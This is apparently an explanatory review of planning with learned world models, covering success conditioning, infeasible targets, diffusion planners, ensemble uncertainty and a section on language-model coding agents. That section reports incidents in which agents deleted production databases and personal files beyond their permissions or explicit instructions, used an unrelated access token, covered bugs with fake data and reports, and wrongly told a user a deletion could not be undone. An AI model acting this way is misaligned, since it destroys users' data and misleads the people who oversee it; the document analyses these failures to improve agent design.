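| The number puzzle 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

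These figures are averages over three training runs, and each shows the best result a method could reach at any requested return. Earlier tests had mostly missed the weakness because they used standard robot simulations and Atari games, which contain little or no randomness.

### When copying success helps

Copying successful episodes is nevertheless a standard way to train AI systems. Developers have a language model attempt many problems, then train it on the attempts that reach the right answer. Russo (2026) proves in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* that the exact version of this method never lowers the chance of success, even in a random environment.

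For a single decision, the proof takes a few lines. Let π₀(a) be the original probability of action a, Q(a) the chance that a succeeds, and V the overall success rate. By Bayes' rule, the share of successes that used action a is

π₊(a) = π₀(a) × Q(a) / V

An agent that chooses actions with these new probabilities has a success rate of

Σ π₊(a) × Q(a) = V + (variance of Q under π₀) / V

A variance can't be negative, so the success rate can't fall. It rises most when the original policy tried actions with very different chances of success. Russo proves that for sequential decisions, the success rate from every situation improves by at least the corresponding amount.

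If the method does badly, it is because it changes the agent's behavior very little. In Russo's example, one action succeeds 49.5% of the time and the other 50.5%. An agent that starts by choosing them equally often ends up choosing the better one 50.5% of the time. This raises its success rate from 50% to 50.005%, only 1% of the possible improvement. The method is also slow to adopt actions that were rare in the original data, and can't adopt one that never appeared.

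Russo's theorem is consistent with Paster and colleagues' findings. An agent that copies rounds that returned 10 doubles its chance of getting 10, from 5% to 10%. Conditioning has improved the measure of success the agent was given, as the theorem guarantees, but the average return, which is the measure that mattered, falls from 2 to 1.

The same thing can happen to the delivery robot. Suppose it has used both routes equally often, for an average of 12.75 minutes.

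| Trips the robot copies | Share of trips through the door | Average time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All of them | 50% | 12.75 minutes |
| Those of 10 minutes or less | 23% | 11.3 minutes |
| Those of 5 minutes or less | 100% | 15.5 minutes |

The stricter standard makes the robot slower because only a lucky trip through the door can meet it. Russo gives a way to choose successes that avoids this. The method rescales the returns to lie between 0 and 1, then marks each episode as a success with a probability equal to its rescaled return. A return of 10 becomes 1 and a return of 3 becomes 0.3, so the gamble counts as a success 10% of the time and the safe action 30%. Copying these successes makes the agent choose the safe action 75% of the time, which raises its average return from 2 to 2.5. Repeating the process with new data raises it to 2.8.

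A cut-off can sometimes work better than this. Russo simulated 100 actions. Ninety-nine returned 0.5 on average, with most results near 0 or 1, while one reliably returned about 0.9. A moderately high cut-off made the reliable action stand out, and the agent improved faster. When the cut-off was too high, mostly the volatile actions passed it, and the average return fell below its starting value.

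Conditioning on success helps if the agent changes only its own choices and the definition of success matches what its designers want. It misleads the agent if the agent expects chance events to go as they did in the successful episodes, or if a worse action can meet the definition more often through luck. In an environment without chance events, the same actions from the same starting point always give the same result, so luck can't mislead the agent.

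The theorem assumes exact conditioning. A real network only approximates the successful behaviour, and Russo's bound on the resulting loss is looser when the successful episodes contain situations that the new policy seldom reaches. This is another effect of luck, since the policy can copy the actions in those episodes but not the chance events that helped them succeed. Ordinary text generation avoids this problem because choosing a word always adds that word to the text.

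### Targets the agent cannot reach

Other planners use a generative model to propose a *target*, a situation or set of situations to aim for, and then work out how to get there. *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning* (Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when the target is impossible to reach. The planner scores a target by the reward it expects along the way plus the value of being there, discounted for delay. The score includes that value even if the agent can never get there, so an impossible target close to the goal can score higher than every plan that would work. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, 2025) uses the term "delusional planning behaviors" for the resulting actions, which are often erratic.

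Zhao and colleagues distinguish between two types of impossible target. A *permanently infeasible* target, such as a picture of a game with no player in it, doesn't exist anywhere in the environment. A *temporarily infeasible* target is a real situation that the agent can't reach from where it is now. The researchers built a game, SwordShieldMonster, to study both. The agent crosses a grid with deadly lava and has to collect a sword and a shield before it approaches a monster. "Has the shield but no sword" is a reasonable target at the start, but the agent can't drop either item, so once it has picked up the sword, it can't reach that target for the rest of the episode. Examining the proposed picture on its own could expose a permanently infeasible target, but not a temporarily infeasible one, because the picture shows a normal moment in the game.

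Their remedy is a *feasibility evaluator*, a separate network that estimates how many steps the agent would need to reach a target. Let D(s, g) be the number of steps from situation s to target g, and let s′ be the situation after one step. The network learns from the rule

D(s, g) ← 1 + D(s′, g)

with D(s′, g) set to 0 if s′ satisfies the target, and to infinity if the episode has ended without reaching it. For an impossible target, no situation ever sets the count to 0, so each round of training pushes the estimate higher.

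The evaluator learns *off-policy*, which means it can learn about one target from steps the agent took while pursuing another. It needs only a recorded step and an estimate of how the agent would continue towards the new target. A single step can therefore be used to learn about many targets, and the evaluator can learn by observing an existing agent without changing it.

The evaluator outputs a distribution over the number of steps to the target instead of a single average. In the experiments, the distribution had 16 bars, one for each number of steps from 1 to 15 and a last one for everything longer, including never arriving. The first five bars add up to the probability of arriving within five steps. An average would hide the difference between a target that always takes eight steps and one that, depending on luck, either takes two steps or is impossible. But a target 20 steps away and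 one the agent can never reach both fall in the last bar, so the distribution can't distinguish them.

The choice of training examples mattered. *Hindsight relabelling*, a common technique, treats a recorded step as if the agent had been aiming for some other situation. That situation usually comes from the same episode, so the evaluator gets few examples of impossible targets and little chance to learn to recognise them. Zhao and colleagues added two other sources. A quarter of their examples used targets from the generator itself, which exposed the evaluator to the generator's mistakes, much as Talvitie's hallucinated replay exposed a model to its own. Another quarter used situations from other episodes of the same task. For example, if the agent picked up the sword first in one episode and the shield first in another, pairing a step from one with a situation from the other can give the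 evaluator a target that is real but no longer reachable.

### What rejecting targets achieved

Zhao and colleagues ran eight sets of experiments, each with 20 training runs, in two small grid games where they could calculate the correct answers. In SwordShieldMonster, they trained agents for 1.5 million steps on 50 maps, each 12 by 12 squares, then tested them on new maps. About 3% of the generator's targets were permanently infeasible and about 5% were temporarily infeasible.

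They first added the evaluator to Skipper, a planner that connects the proposed targets into a network of routes and looks for the best path. Skipper's distance estimates became more accurate for both types of impossible target. It chose such targets less often and succeeded more often on the new maps.

LEAP, another planner, searches for a single chain of intermediate goals, so one impossible goal ruins the plan. If it drew three goals at random from a generator that is wrong 8% of the time, 22% of its chains would contain an impossible goal. The search can make this worse by favouring impossible goals that seem to offer a shortcut. LEAP failed too often on the 12-by-12 maps for the researchers to analyse the results, so they tested it on 8-by-8 maps instead. The evaluator also reduced the number of impossible goals in LEAP's plans there, and LEAP did better on new maps. It improved more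 in the second game, where the agent starts with both items and temporarily infeasible targets don't occur.

The evaluator also helped a version of Dyna, which learns from imagined steps as well as real ones. The researchers discarded an imagined step if the evaluator estimated less than a 5% chance of reaching the predicted situation in one step. The agent's value estimates became more accurate, and its performance improved.

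The best mixture of training examples varied with the agent and the game. Skipper did best with targets from other episodes in SwordShieldMonster and with targets from the generator in the second game. LEAP did best with the generator's targets in both games. The researchers used all the sources by default because a designer won't usually know in advance which mistakes will be most common.

These games also make it easy to tell whether the agent has reached a target, because the program can compare two grids exactly. Zhao and colleagues adapted the method to DreamerV2, an agent that works from images and whose internal state never repeats exactly, so they had to define "reached" by approximate similarity. They didn't have enough computing power to get results. If the evaluator rejects every target, the agent also needs a fallback, such as generating more targets or exploring at random.

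### Diffusion plans with impossible steps

Image generators are often *diffusion models*, which start with random noise and remove it bit by bit until a picture appears. A diffusion planner does the same with a whole trajectory. It generates all the states together, from first to last, which avoids the compounding errors of a step-by-step rollout. But the process doesn't guarantee that each state can follow from the one before, so a planned path through a maze may go straight through a wall.

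Searching for a high score makes infeasible paths more likely. *Refining Diffusion Planner for Reliable Behavior Synthesis by Automatic Detection of Infeasible Plans* (Lee, Kim and Choi, 2023) describes how Diffuser, an influential early planner, steers generation towards trajectories weighted by exp(reward). Diffuser adjusts the predicted states as well as the actions, so the dynamics aren't held fixed. Suppose one in 1,000 of the model's ordinary trajectories crosses a wall, and crossing earns 10 more reward than any legal route. Exact weighting would multiply the odds of a crossing by about 22,000, so 96% of the resulting plans would go through the wall.

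Newer planners often generate trajectories without steering and then pick the one with the best score. They have the same problem if they generate enough trajectories. If 1% of trajectories cross a wall, a batch of 50 has about a 40% chance of containing at least one that does, and a batch of 500 has a 99% chance. The scoring network may rank the impossible trajectory first because it estimates how much reward a trajectory would bring if it happened.

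Many of these planners carry out only the first action and then plan again, which should limit the damage from errors later in the plan. But Lu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Diffusion Planners by Self-Supervised Action Gating with Energies*, point out that the error may be in the first step. The plan is scored as if the agent will reach the next predicted state. If no action leads there, the score doesn't indicate the value of the action the agent is about to take, and the agent has to make its next plan from a state it didn't predict.

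#### Adding noise and trying to restore the plan

Lee and colleagues detect bad plans with a measure called the *restoration gap*. They add noise to a finished plan, have the diffusion model remove it, and measure how far the result is from the original:

restoration gap = average distance between the plan and its restored version

The model has learned to turn noise into trajectories like those in its training data. If noise is added to a normal route, the model therefore tends to restore it nearly unchanged, but it tends to turn a route through a wall into a different one. In a large maze, plans that crossed walls generally had larger gaps between the original and restored versions than other plans did.

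They also prove a suitable threshold can keep the rates of false alarms and missed bad plans as low as required. The proof assumes the model's corrections are always below a certain size for normal plans and well above it for bad ones. This is a strong assumption, since it already implies that the model responds differently to the two groups. An unusual but possible route might also have a large gap, because the test measures resemblance to the training data.

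To improve plans as well as detect bad ones, Lee and colleagues trained a second network to predict the gap and steered generation towards plans with a small predicted gap. The planner could exploit this network's mistakes too, so they added a penalty that applies when the predicted gap depends too heavily on a few isolated steps, which they took as a sign that the guidance might be unreliable.

#### Checking the first few steps

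Lu and colleagues' method, SAGE, leaves the diffusion model alone and changes only how the planner chooses among its trajectories. They trained one network to turn each state into a compressed description, and another to predict the next description from the current one and the action. Both learned from recorded data. For each candidate plan, SAGE computes an *energy*, the average difference between the predicted descriptions and those of the planned states, over the first ten steps. It discards the 20% of candidates with the highest energy and picks the remaining plan with the highest value of

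score − 0.1 × energy

To test the measure, the researchers shuffled the actions within a short stretch of recorded trajectories, so that the actions no longer matched the movements. A random step from the shuffled stretch had a higher energy than a random normal step 94% to 99% of the time, depending on the type of task. The researchers then added SAGE to DV, a strong generate-and-pick planner, and compared the average scores with those of earlier systems. RGG is Lee and colleagues' method of steering by the restoration gap.

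| Tasks | Diffuser | RGG | DV | DV with SAGE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simulated walking and running | 77.5 | 81.2 | 82.9 | 84.4 |
| Simple mazes | 119.5 | 135.5 | 161.6 | 163.1 |
| Mazes with a four-legged robot | 13.3 | – | 81.6 | 84.5 |
| Kitchen tasks with a robot arm | 54.1 | – | 81.8 | 85.6 |

Across all 18 tasks, SAGE raised DV's average score by 2.1 points (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 2.8) and made planning about 7% slower. The improvement in the simple mazes could have been due to chance. DV has no separate check for impossible steps, yet it beat RGG in both groups of tasks that had RGG scores. Checking feasibility is one way to make a diffusion planner more reliable, but in these tests a better generator and scoring method made more difference.

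Checking 20 or more steps could reduce performance, because the checking network's errors built up and a brief impossible step had less effect on the average. Giving the energy too much weight also made the planner choose predictable plans over plans with higher reward. Lu and colleagues' check compares the plan with another learned model, so it can miss a false step if both models make the same mistake.

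#### Moving each state to one the robot can reach

*DDAT* (Bouvier, Ryu and colleagues, 2025) aims to prevent impossible steps altogether. It calls a trajectory *dynamically admissible* if, at every step, some action the robot can take leads from the current state to the next one. Generating only actions would guarantee this, because the resulting states are possible by definition. But action sequences tend to be jerkier than state sequences and harder for a model to learn, which makes the plans worse.

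DDAT instead generates states and corrects them one at a time, using a simulator of the robot. From the current state, it simulates every combination of extreme actions, such as each motor at full power forwards or backwards. The results form the corners of a region that approximates all the states the robot could reach in one step. If the planned next state is outside the region, DDAT moves it to the nearest point inside, then repeats the process from there. The number of simulations per step doubles with each motor, from 8 for three motors to 4,096 for twelve.

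Correcting each step separately can move the whole trajectory far from the original plan. This happened with a simulated hopping robot, where every corrected step was admissible but the path drifted far from the plan, even though an admissible path existed close by. As one remedy, Bouvier and colleagues propose also pulling each corrected state towards a reference trajectory. They also apply corrections while training the diffusion model and generating plans, mostly in the later stages, when the trajectory is no longer just noise. The model can then learn to produce trajectories that need less correction.

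DDAT successfully guided the Unitree GO2, a four-legged robot, between cones without replanning. An ordinary diffusion planner failed the same test.

The guarantee is weaker for legged robots and others that make sudden contact with things. DDAT assumes that every state between the corners of the region is reachable, which is reasonable for smooth motion over short steps but can fail when a foot hits the ground. Bouvier and colleagues found that this made little difference in their experiments. The guarantee also depends on the simulator's accuracy. If the real floor is more slippery than the simulated one, the robot may be unable to follow a trajectory in which every step passed the test.

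## Language-model agents that assume their actions worked

A robot on a slippery floor soon gets evidence that its plan has gone wrong, because its sensors keep measuring its position. A language-model agent working on a computer gets only the text its commands return, which may not show whether they worked, as in the earlier example of deleting a file. Since 2025, several users have lost files or databases after an agent acted on an expectation that nobody had checked.

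### A world model made of text

Most of these agents have no separate simulator. A program sends the language model a running text containing the user's request, any standing rules, and every command so far with its output. The model writes the next command, the program runs it and adds the output to the text, and the loop repeats. The model's weights encode what commands usually do, such as that `mkdir` creates a folder. Facts about the particular computer come mostly from the running text, which includes them only if the agent has checked them or someone has provided them.

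The planners in earlier sections keep predicted states apart from observed ones. A language-model agent's text usually marks command outputs, but the model can rely just as heavily on its own sentences. If it writes "The folder now exists, so I'll move the files", that sentence is in its input at the next step, alongside the command outputs. In van Zee and colleagues' terms, a weak belief, which depends on the plan, has turned into a strong one, so nothing removes it if the plan fails.

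Many agents can also send several commands at once, so they choose the later ones before seeing the result of the first. Sometimes a result exists but never reaches the model. In a Hacker News discussion, one user describes coding tools that didn't tell the model a command had failed, or cut the command's output so short that it was useless. In such cases, the fault is in the program around the model.

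Even rare failures matter if the agent never notices them. If each command independently fails 2% of the time and the agent always assumes success, it has a 45% chance of making at least one false assumption in a 30-command task.

An agent can also write an invented result into its environment. In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with Replit's coding agent. Creative Collaboration's *Two major AI coding tools wiped out user data* (2025), a repost of an Ars Technica report, quotes his complaint that the agent covered up bugs with fake data and fake reports. It had filled one database with 4,000 fictional people. An agent that later queried this database to check whether the app worked would have found plausible records.

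### Three kinds of false belief

An agent can be wrong about the current state s, about the effects of an action, which it models as P̂(s′ | s, a), or about whether an action it has taken succeeded. In the last case, the agent fills in s′ from its prediction instead of observing it.

The delivery robot could make all three mistakes at a door. It might be wrong about which door it is at. It might expect a push to open a door it has to pull. Or it might push the door, assume the door has opened, and plan its next movement as if it were on the far side.

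Each mistake needs a different check. The robot can look before it acts to see whether it is at the right door, and look afterwards to see whether the door has opened. To learn which way the door opens, it needs evidence from a sign or from gently trying the door. One mistake can also cause another, because an agent that doesn't notice a failure takes its next action with a false belief about the current state.

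An agent can act on a false belief and still get a good result. A commenter on frontpage describes an agent running Anthropic's Claude that deleted a program file by mistake, noticed, and restored it with what the commenter calls the wrong command. The command worked because the user had told the agent to save a version after every step.

### A false belief about what a command does

The software company Docker describes a simple example in its *Coding Agent Horror Stories*. According to a bug report from 28 November 2025, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code had accidentally created a folder named "~". To clean up, it ran `rm -rf ~`, which deletes a folder and everything in it without asking for confirmation. But the shell, the program that interprets typed commands, replaces an unquoted `~` with the location of the user's home folder before `rm` starts, so the command targeted the user's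 own files.

The agent wrongly assumed that `rm -rf ~` would delete the folder named "~". It was right that this folder existed, so listing the folders around it would have seemed to confirm that the command was safe. The agent needed to run `echo ~`, which would have shown that the shell replaces `~` with the path to the home directory. It could then have deleted the right folder with `rm -r ./~`, because the shell makes the replacement only at the beginning of a word.

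An agent can also take a destructive step because it wrongly assumes that a later step will undo the damage. Another commenter on frontpage reported that GitHub Copilot garbled a file while editing it, then wrote that it would delete the file and recreate it from memory. It deleted the file, but its context no longer contained enough of the original to rebuild it.

### A false belief about a storage volume

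PocketOS makes booking software for car rental companies. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database in nine seconds. The founder, Jer Crane, published the command and the agent's later explanation in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was working in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate setup for testing changes, when it found that a login credential didn't match. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the data. To do so, it searched for an access token, found one in an unrelated file and sent Railway a delete request.

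The agent wrote afterwards that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. But the volume held the production data, which PocketOS's customers were using. By this account, the agent knew the command would delete a volume but was wrong about what depended on that volume. It also wrote that it hadn't checked whether staging and production shared the volume's ID, a check that would have exposed the mistake.

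The agent also lacked some knowledge of what the action does, since it wrote that it hadn't read Railway's documentation. Railway's dashboard gave users 48 hours to reverse a deletion, but a deletion requested directly by a program took effect at once. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway employee had explained this to another customer who lost a volume on 13 April. Someone who knew Railway only from its dashboard could easily have expected a chance to undo the deletion.

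The people involved also had false beliefs. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know it could delete volumes. Railway stored PocketOS's regular backups on the same volume as the data, so the newest copy Crane could restore was three months old. The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the companies reconstruct the bookings from payments, calendars and emails.

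More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover the data. It later recovered the database. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab explains that the company also keeps off-site disaster backups. The deletion had made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard, so checking there would have given the wrong answer.

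### A false belief that a folder existed

In July 2025, the product manager Anuraag Gupta asked Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, to rename its current folder and move the contents to a new folder called "anuraag_xyz project". According to WinBuzzer's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025), the agent correctly noted that it couldn't rename a folder it was inside. It ran `mkdir` to create the new folder, didn't notice that the command had failed, and began moving files into a folder that didn't exist.

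The agent wrongly assumed that running `mkdir` had created the folder. Listing the surrounding directory would have shown that the folder was missing, but the agent issued every later command as if it existed. When Gupta couldn't find the new folder, he asked the agent to undo its work, and it looked for the files in the same nonexistent folder.

It is less clear how the files were lost. According to WinBuzzer, when the destination folder doesn't exist, Windows treats its name as a new name for the file, so each file replaced the one before. Mashable, quoted on Slashdot, likewise reports that only the last file survived. But several commenters on frontpage doubt this. One says Windows refuses to move several files to a single filename. Another points out that the last file should have turned up under the new name, but the session's output shows no such file.

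A check after the first move would have helped under either explanation. That command affected only loose files, so if the agent had looked for them at their destination, it could have stopped before moving the subfolders.

But the agent may not have been able to look. It repeatedly stated that it could see only the project folder, and the new folder was supposed to be outside that folder. If so, it should have asked Gupta to check. Gupta didn't get the files back, but the loss was limited because he had kept his experiments in a separate test folder.

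### Permissions, confirmations and undoing mistakes

Crane writes that Railway's tokens could not be restricted. Abdelwahab replies that Railway offered narrower ones, including tokens for a single project or environment, but admits that its website didn't make the choice obvious. PocketOS's token gave access to everything in the account. If the token had been limited to staging, the request to delete production data would have failed, and the agent would have received an error message that contradicted its belief.

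Restricting an agent's permissions can also keep it from seeing useful information. Gemini CLI's restriction to one folder protected the rest of Gupta's computer, but if it worked as the agent described, it also kept the agent from seeing the files' destination.

Written rules are weaker because the model can ignore them. PocketOS's agent had instructions not to run destructive commands unless the user asked for them. Replit's agent deleted a database with records on 1,206 executives and nearly 1,200 companies after Lemkin had told it to make no changes. In early 2026, Nick Davidov, who runs a venture capital firm, gave Anthropic's agent Claude Cowork permission to delete only temporary Office files. According to Docker, the agent deleted a folder with 15 years of family photos.

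Railway's system deleted PocketOS's volume without asking for confirmation. An "Are you sure?" prompt might not have helped, because an agent that believes it is deleting test data can answer yes. A message that the volume contained production data would have contradicted that belief. Crane also wants confirmations that an agent cannot complete, such as approval by text message. Railway instead extended its 48-hour delay to deletions requested by programs. A delay helps even if neither the agent nor the user spots the mistake beforehand, as long as somebody notices it before the delay ends.

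An agent can also be wrong about whether a mistake can be undone. After deleting Lemkin's database, Replit's agent told him he could not restore an earlier version. Lemkin tried anyway, and it worked. If he had trusted the agent, he would have lost the data. The agent's error resembles that of the delivery robot that underestimates the chance that a door is open and never tries it. In *Remediation*, the engineer Jack Vanlightly argues that designers should give much more attention to how agents recover from their mistakes.

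### Why a confession is weak evidence

Crane, Gupta and Lemkin all received messages from their agents that read like confessions. Crane's agent at PocketOS listed the rules it had broken, Gupta's Gemini CLI agent wrote of its "gross incompetence", and Lemkin's Replit agent wrote that it had panicked when a query came back empty. Crane presents his agent's message as an admission on the record.

When an unhappy user asks an agent why it ran a command, the model reads the text so far and writes a plausible reply. It can do this without recovering what led to the command. A commenter on frontpage suggests writing a fictional record of an agent's actions and asking the model why it took them, and says the model will explain those too. A convincing explanation is therefore poor evidence that the reasoning it describes took place.

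Creative Collaboration goes further, stating that language models cannot assess their own abilities because they lack insight into how they work. The case against relying on confessions doesn't depend on that general claim. Other evidence can support some parts of a confession but not others. The record of a session can show whether the agent looked up the volume before deleting it, but it is much harder to establish that the agent believed the volume belonged only to staging. The agent might have sent the same request and written the same confession without considering the difference between staging and production at all. Describing this case as a false belief about the state therefore relies partly on the agent's own account.

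Gemini CLI guessed in its message that `mkdir` "likely failed silently". Gupta wrote that he knew almost nothing about the Windows command line and had used AI to help with his analysis. WinBuzzer then reported the result of his analysis as the cause, including his explanation of the overwritten files, which commenters dispute.

Asking the agent why it acted can still suggest explanations. Another commenter on frontpage points out that a model can read a long session much faster than a person can, and that some tools give it text they don't show the user. An engineer can then test the agent's explanation with a version of Ward and colleagues' behavioural test. For PocketOS, the engineer would make a harmless copy of the system, restart the agent from the text as it stood just before the deletion, and add the fact that the volume holds production data. The engineer would run this many times,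 with and without the added fact, because the model's choices can vary. If the agent deleted the volume equally often in both versions, a mistaken belief about staging probably wasn't the reason.

### Giving agents a simulator

These incidents don't show how common such mistakes are, because people seldom write about an agent that moved their files correctly. Controlled tests can count successes as well as failures. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents make good use of a simulator when they have one.

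The researchers tested nine models that handle both text and images on four kinds of task: crossing a frozen lake without falling into a hole, finding an object in a building, moving things with a robot arm, and solving Sokoban puzzles. An agent could try an action in a simulator, which was a copy of the environment in its current state, and see pictures of the result before deciding what to do in the real task. Using a copy largely removed errors in the world model, so the experiment could focus on how agents used the simulator.

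Each model attempted the tasks without the simulator, with the option of using it, and with instructions to use it before every action. In the table, "use" is the share of attempts in which the agent consulted the optional simulator at least once. The other columns give success rates.

| Model | Use | No simulator | Optional | Required |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 21% | 47% | 48% | 38% |
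| GPT-5-mini | 61% | 41% | 43% | 16% |
| GPT-4o | 18% | 40% | 36% | 30% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27% | 27% | 22% | 4% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 99.6% | 35% | 27% | 23% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 66% | 42% | 38% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 22% | 37% | 33% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 53% | 40% | 34% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7% | 20% | 20% | 8% |

With the optional simulator, six models did worse, two did slightly better and one did the same. All nine did worse when required to use it. The clearest benefit was for GPT-5 on the frozen lake, where a single wrong move can end the attempt. Its success rate there rose from 77% to 89% with the optional simulator and to 91% with the required one.

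The researchers also gave the models questions about images, many of them about where objects are in space. The simulator for these questions was Wan2.1, which generates video from a written request. Five of the nine models used it for fewer than 1% of the questions, and GPT-5 never did. Average accuracy changed by at most one percentage point.

To see when the simulator helped, Qian and colleagues compared each model's attempts at the same problems with and without it. On the robot tasks and games, they counted more cases of harm than help overall. But the simulator can't have caused all of these changes. On one set of picture questions, GPT-5 never used the optional video generator, yet 6.9% of its answers changed from wrong to right and 6.5% from right to wrong. In the building task, Qwen2.5-VL-72B used the simulator in 0.3% of its attempts, but 31% of its results changed. Much of the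 apparent help and harm must therefore come from variation between attempts or from the longer instructions that described the tool.

The drop with the required simulator is too large and consistent to dismiss in this way, but the turn limit partly explains it. An attempt lasted at most 15 turns, and each simulation used one. When simulations were compulsory, GPT-4o-mini averaged about 12 per attempt, which left it only two or three turns to act. The frozen lake takes few moves, which may be why GPT-5 could simulate there and still have enough turns to act.

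The instructions may also have discouraged agents from trusting the simulator. The frozen lake instructions described the simulator's output as "predictive, not authoritative", even though it came from a copy of the environment. This is sensible advice for an ordinary world model, but in this test it could lead an agent to disregard good evidence.

Qian and colleagues examined 60 cases by hand and used GPT-4o to classify the rest. GPT-4o's labels matched the human judgement of the main reason in 82% of the 60 cases. When simulations helped, they mostly improved the agent's plan or its understanding of the situation. When they hurt, the agent often repeated the same actions or kept replanning without making progress. Agents that ran more simulations succeeded less often, though a difficult problem could cause both the extra simulations and the failure.

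The newest model in the study was GPT-5, released in August 2025, so later agents may use simulators better. The researchers left out Claude and Gemini, the models behind the PocketOS and Gemini CLI incidents, because of cost. They measured only whether agents simulated actions before taking them, and an agent could do this well but still fail to check afterwards that a folder existed.

### Questions that invite the expected answer

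On the picture questions, agents mostly used the video generator to confirm an answer they already had. This sometimes stopped them from giving a wrong answer. But when the first guess was wrong, the generator could produce a convincing scene that matched it, making the agent more confident in its mistake.

The value of an answer depends on how likely it would be if the guess were wrong. In terms of odds, the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong:

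new odds = old odds × P(answer | guess right) / P(answer | guess wrong)

Suppose an agent is 60% sure that, seen from the door of a room, a chair stands to the left of a table. It asks a video generator for the view from the door "with the chair on the left". The generator follows instructions, so it shows the chair on the left 95% of the time if the guess is right and 90% of the time if it is wrong. Seeing the chair there should raise the agent's confidence to only 61%. If the agent instead asks for the view without mentioning the chair, suppose the generator puts the chair on the left 80% of the time if the guess is right and 30% of the time if it is wrong. Seeing the chair on the left should then raise the agent's confidence to 80%.

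Qian and colleagues suggest that agents should consider several possible answers, simulate each one and choose the one that best fits what they have observed. They didn't test this method. It would work only if the agent compared the simulations with the original picture, because a generator that follows instructions can make every possibility look convincing.

An agent can test an action in a copy of the environment without describing the result it expects. When a language model instead predicts what its own command will do, the request for that prediction may already contain the assumption that needs testing. Even a check on a real system can be unhelpful if it is badly chosen. If PocketOS's agent had checked whether the volume existed on Railway, the result would have been the same whether the volume held test data or customers' bookings. A list of the services that used the volume would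 have distinguished between the two.

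## Estimating where the model cannot be trusted

PocketOS's agent could have found out what was on the storage volume by running one more command. Often no such check exists, and an agent has to judge whether to trust a prediction before it sees the outcome. Most methods for doing this try to estimate *epistemic uncertainty*, the uncertainty that more data would reduce.

### Comparing several models

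A neural network returns a prediction for any situation, even one unlike anything in its training data. To find out which predictions the training data supports, researchers train an *ensemble*, a set of networks that all learn to predict the same thing.

1. They make several versions of the recorded data. Each version is a random sample in which some records appear more than once and others not at all.
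2. They train one network on each version, starting from different random weights.
3. They give every network the same state and action, and measure how far apart the predictions are, for example by their standard deviation. This is the ensemble's *disagreement*, u(s, a).

Training pulls all the networks in an ensemble towards the same answer where there are many similar records. Where there are none, their answers depend on the starting weights and on luck, so they tend to differ. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a choice between two slot machines. Networks trained on records from only one machine disagreed roughly ten times as much about the other machine's payout.

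Disagreement between networks doesn't measure the uncertainty that comes from chance. If a lift takes anywhere from 0 to 4 minutes to arrive, well-trained networks will all predict that range, so they agree even though nobody knows how long the next wait will be. *When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) separates the two kinds of uncertainty by having each network predict both an average and a spread. The spread represents chance, and differences between the networks represent missing data.

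### Subtracting a penalty from the reward

Suppose the delivery robot could also cross a courtyard, which it has seldom done. Five networks predict the time for each route.

| Route | Predicted minutes | Average | Disagreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Corridor | 9.8, 9.9, 10.0, 10.1, 10.2 | 10 | 0.16 |
| Courtyard | 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 | 8 | 1.58 |

Going by the averages, the robot would cross the courtyard. A cautious planner instead uses the penalized reward

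r̃ = r − λu

where λ sets how much the disagreement counts. With λ = 2, the courtyard scores −11.2 and the corridor −10.3, so the robot takes the corridor. The choice reverses when λ reaches about 1.4.

If the courtyard really takes 12 minutes, a λ of 1 is too low, and the robot loses 2 minutes on every trip. If it takes 8, a λ of 2 is too high, and the robot again loses 2 minutes on every trip. In that case it also never collects the records that would bring the networks into agreement. The networks disagree by the same amount in both cases, so the designer can't use the disagreement to choose λ.

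In *MOPO*, an influential early method of this kind, Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020) derived a λ that guarantees a minimum true return. Suppose that rewards are between 0 and 1, and that u is never smaller than the total variation distance between the predicted and true next states. By the reasoning of the simulation lemma, an error of size u can then make later reward at most γu/(1 − γ) lower than predicted. If the planner subtracts that amount at every step, the penalized return can't be higher than the true return, so maximizing it raises the guaranteed minimum. They also prove that the resulting policy's true return is lower than any other policy's by at most twice the total penalty that the other policy incurs in the model.

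With γ = 0.99, this makes λ equal to 99, so an error of 0.01 would cancel almost the entire reward for a step. There is also no known way to calculate a u that is always large enough. MOPO uses the largest spread that any network in the ensemble predicts and leaves the user to tune λ. That spread mostly reflects chance rather than disagreement among the networks.

Yu and colleagues tested MOPO on D4RL, a benchmark in which agents learn to control simulated robots from recorded data alone. A score of 0 matches random behaviour and 100 matches an expert. The penalty raised the average score on 11 of 12 sets of recordings. On the twelfth, which mixed expert and mediocre runs of a hopping robot, it lowered the score from 56 to 24, while imitating the recorded actions scored 112. The penalty helped most when a four-legged robot had to learn to run at an angle from recordings of it running straight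 ahead. The return was 2,531 with the penalty and 14 without it, and the best recorded run would have earned 2,312. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) later adapted MOPO's penalty for real robots.

Newer results make the penalty look less necessary. Ni and colleagues' agent, NEUBAY, has no penalty. In each simulated episode, it treats one randomly chosen network from an ensemble of 100 as the real world. It remembers what has happened so far, so it can learn to try something unfamiliar and change its behaviour if the result is bad. In the example of the two slot machines, a heavily penalized agent always plays the familiar one, while the agent without a penalty tries the other first and loses a little if it is worse or gains a lot if it is better.

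The researchers then added penalties of different sizes to NEUBAY. They divided the disagreement by its average in the recorded data, so a λ of 1 subtracts one unit of reward in a typical recorded situation. The table gives average scores.

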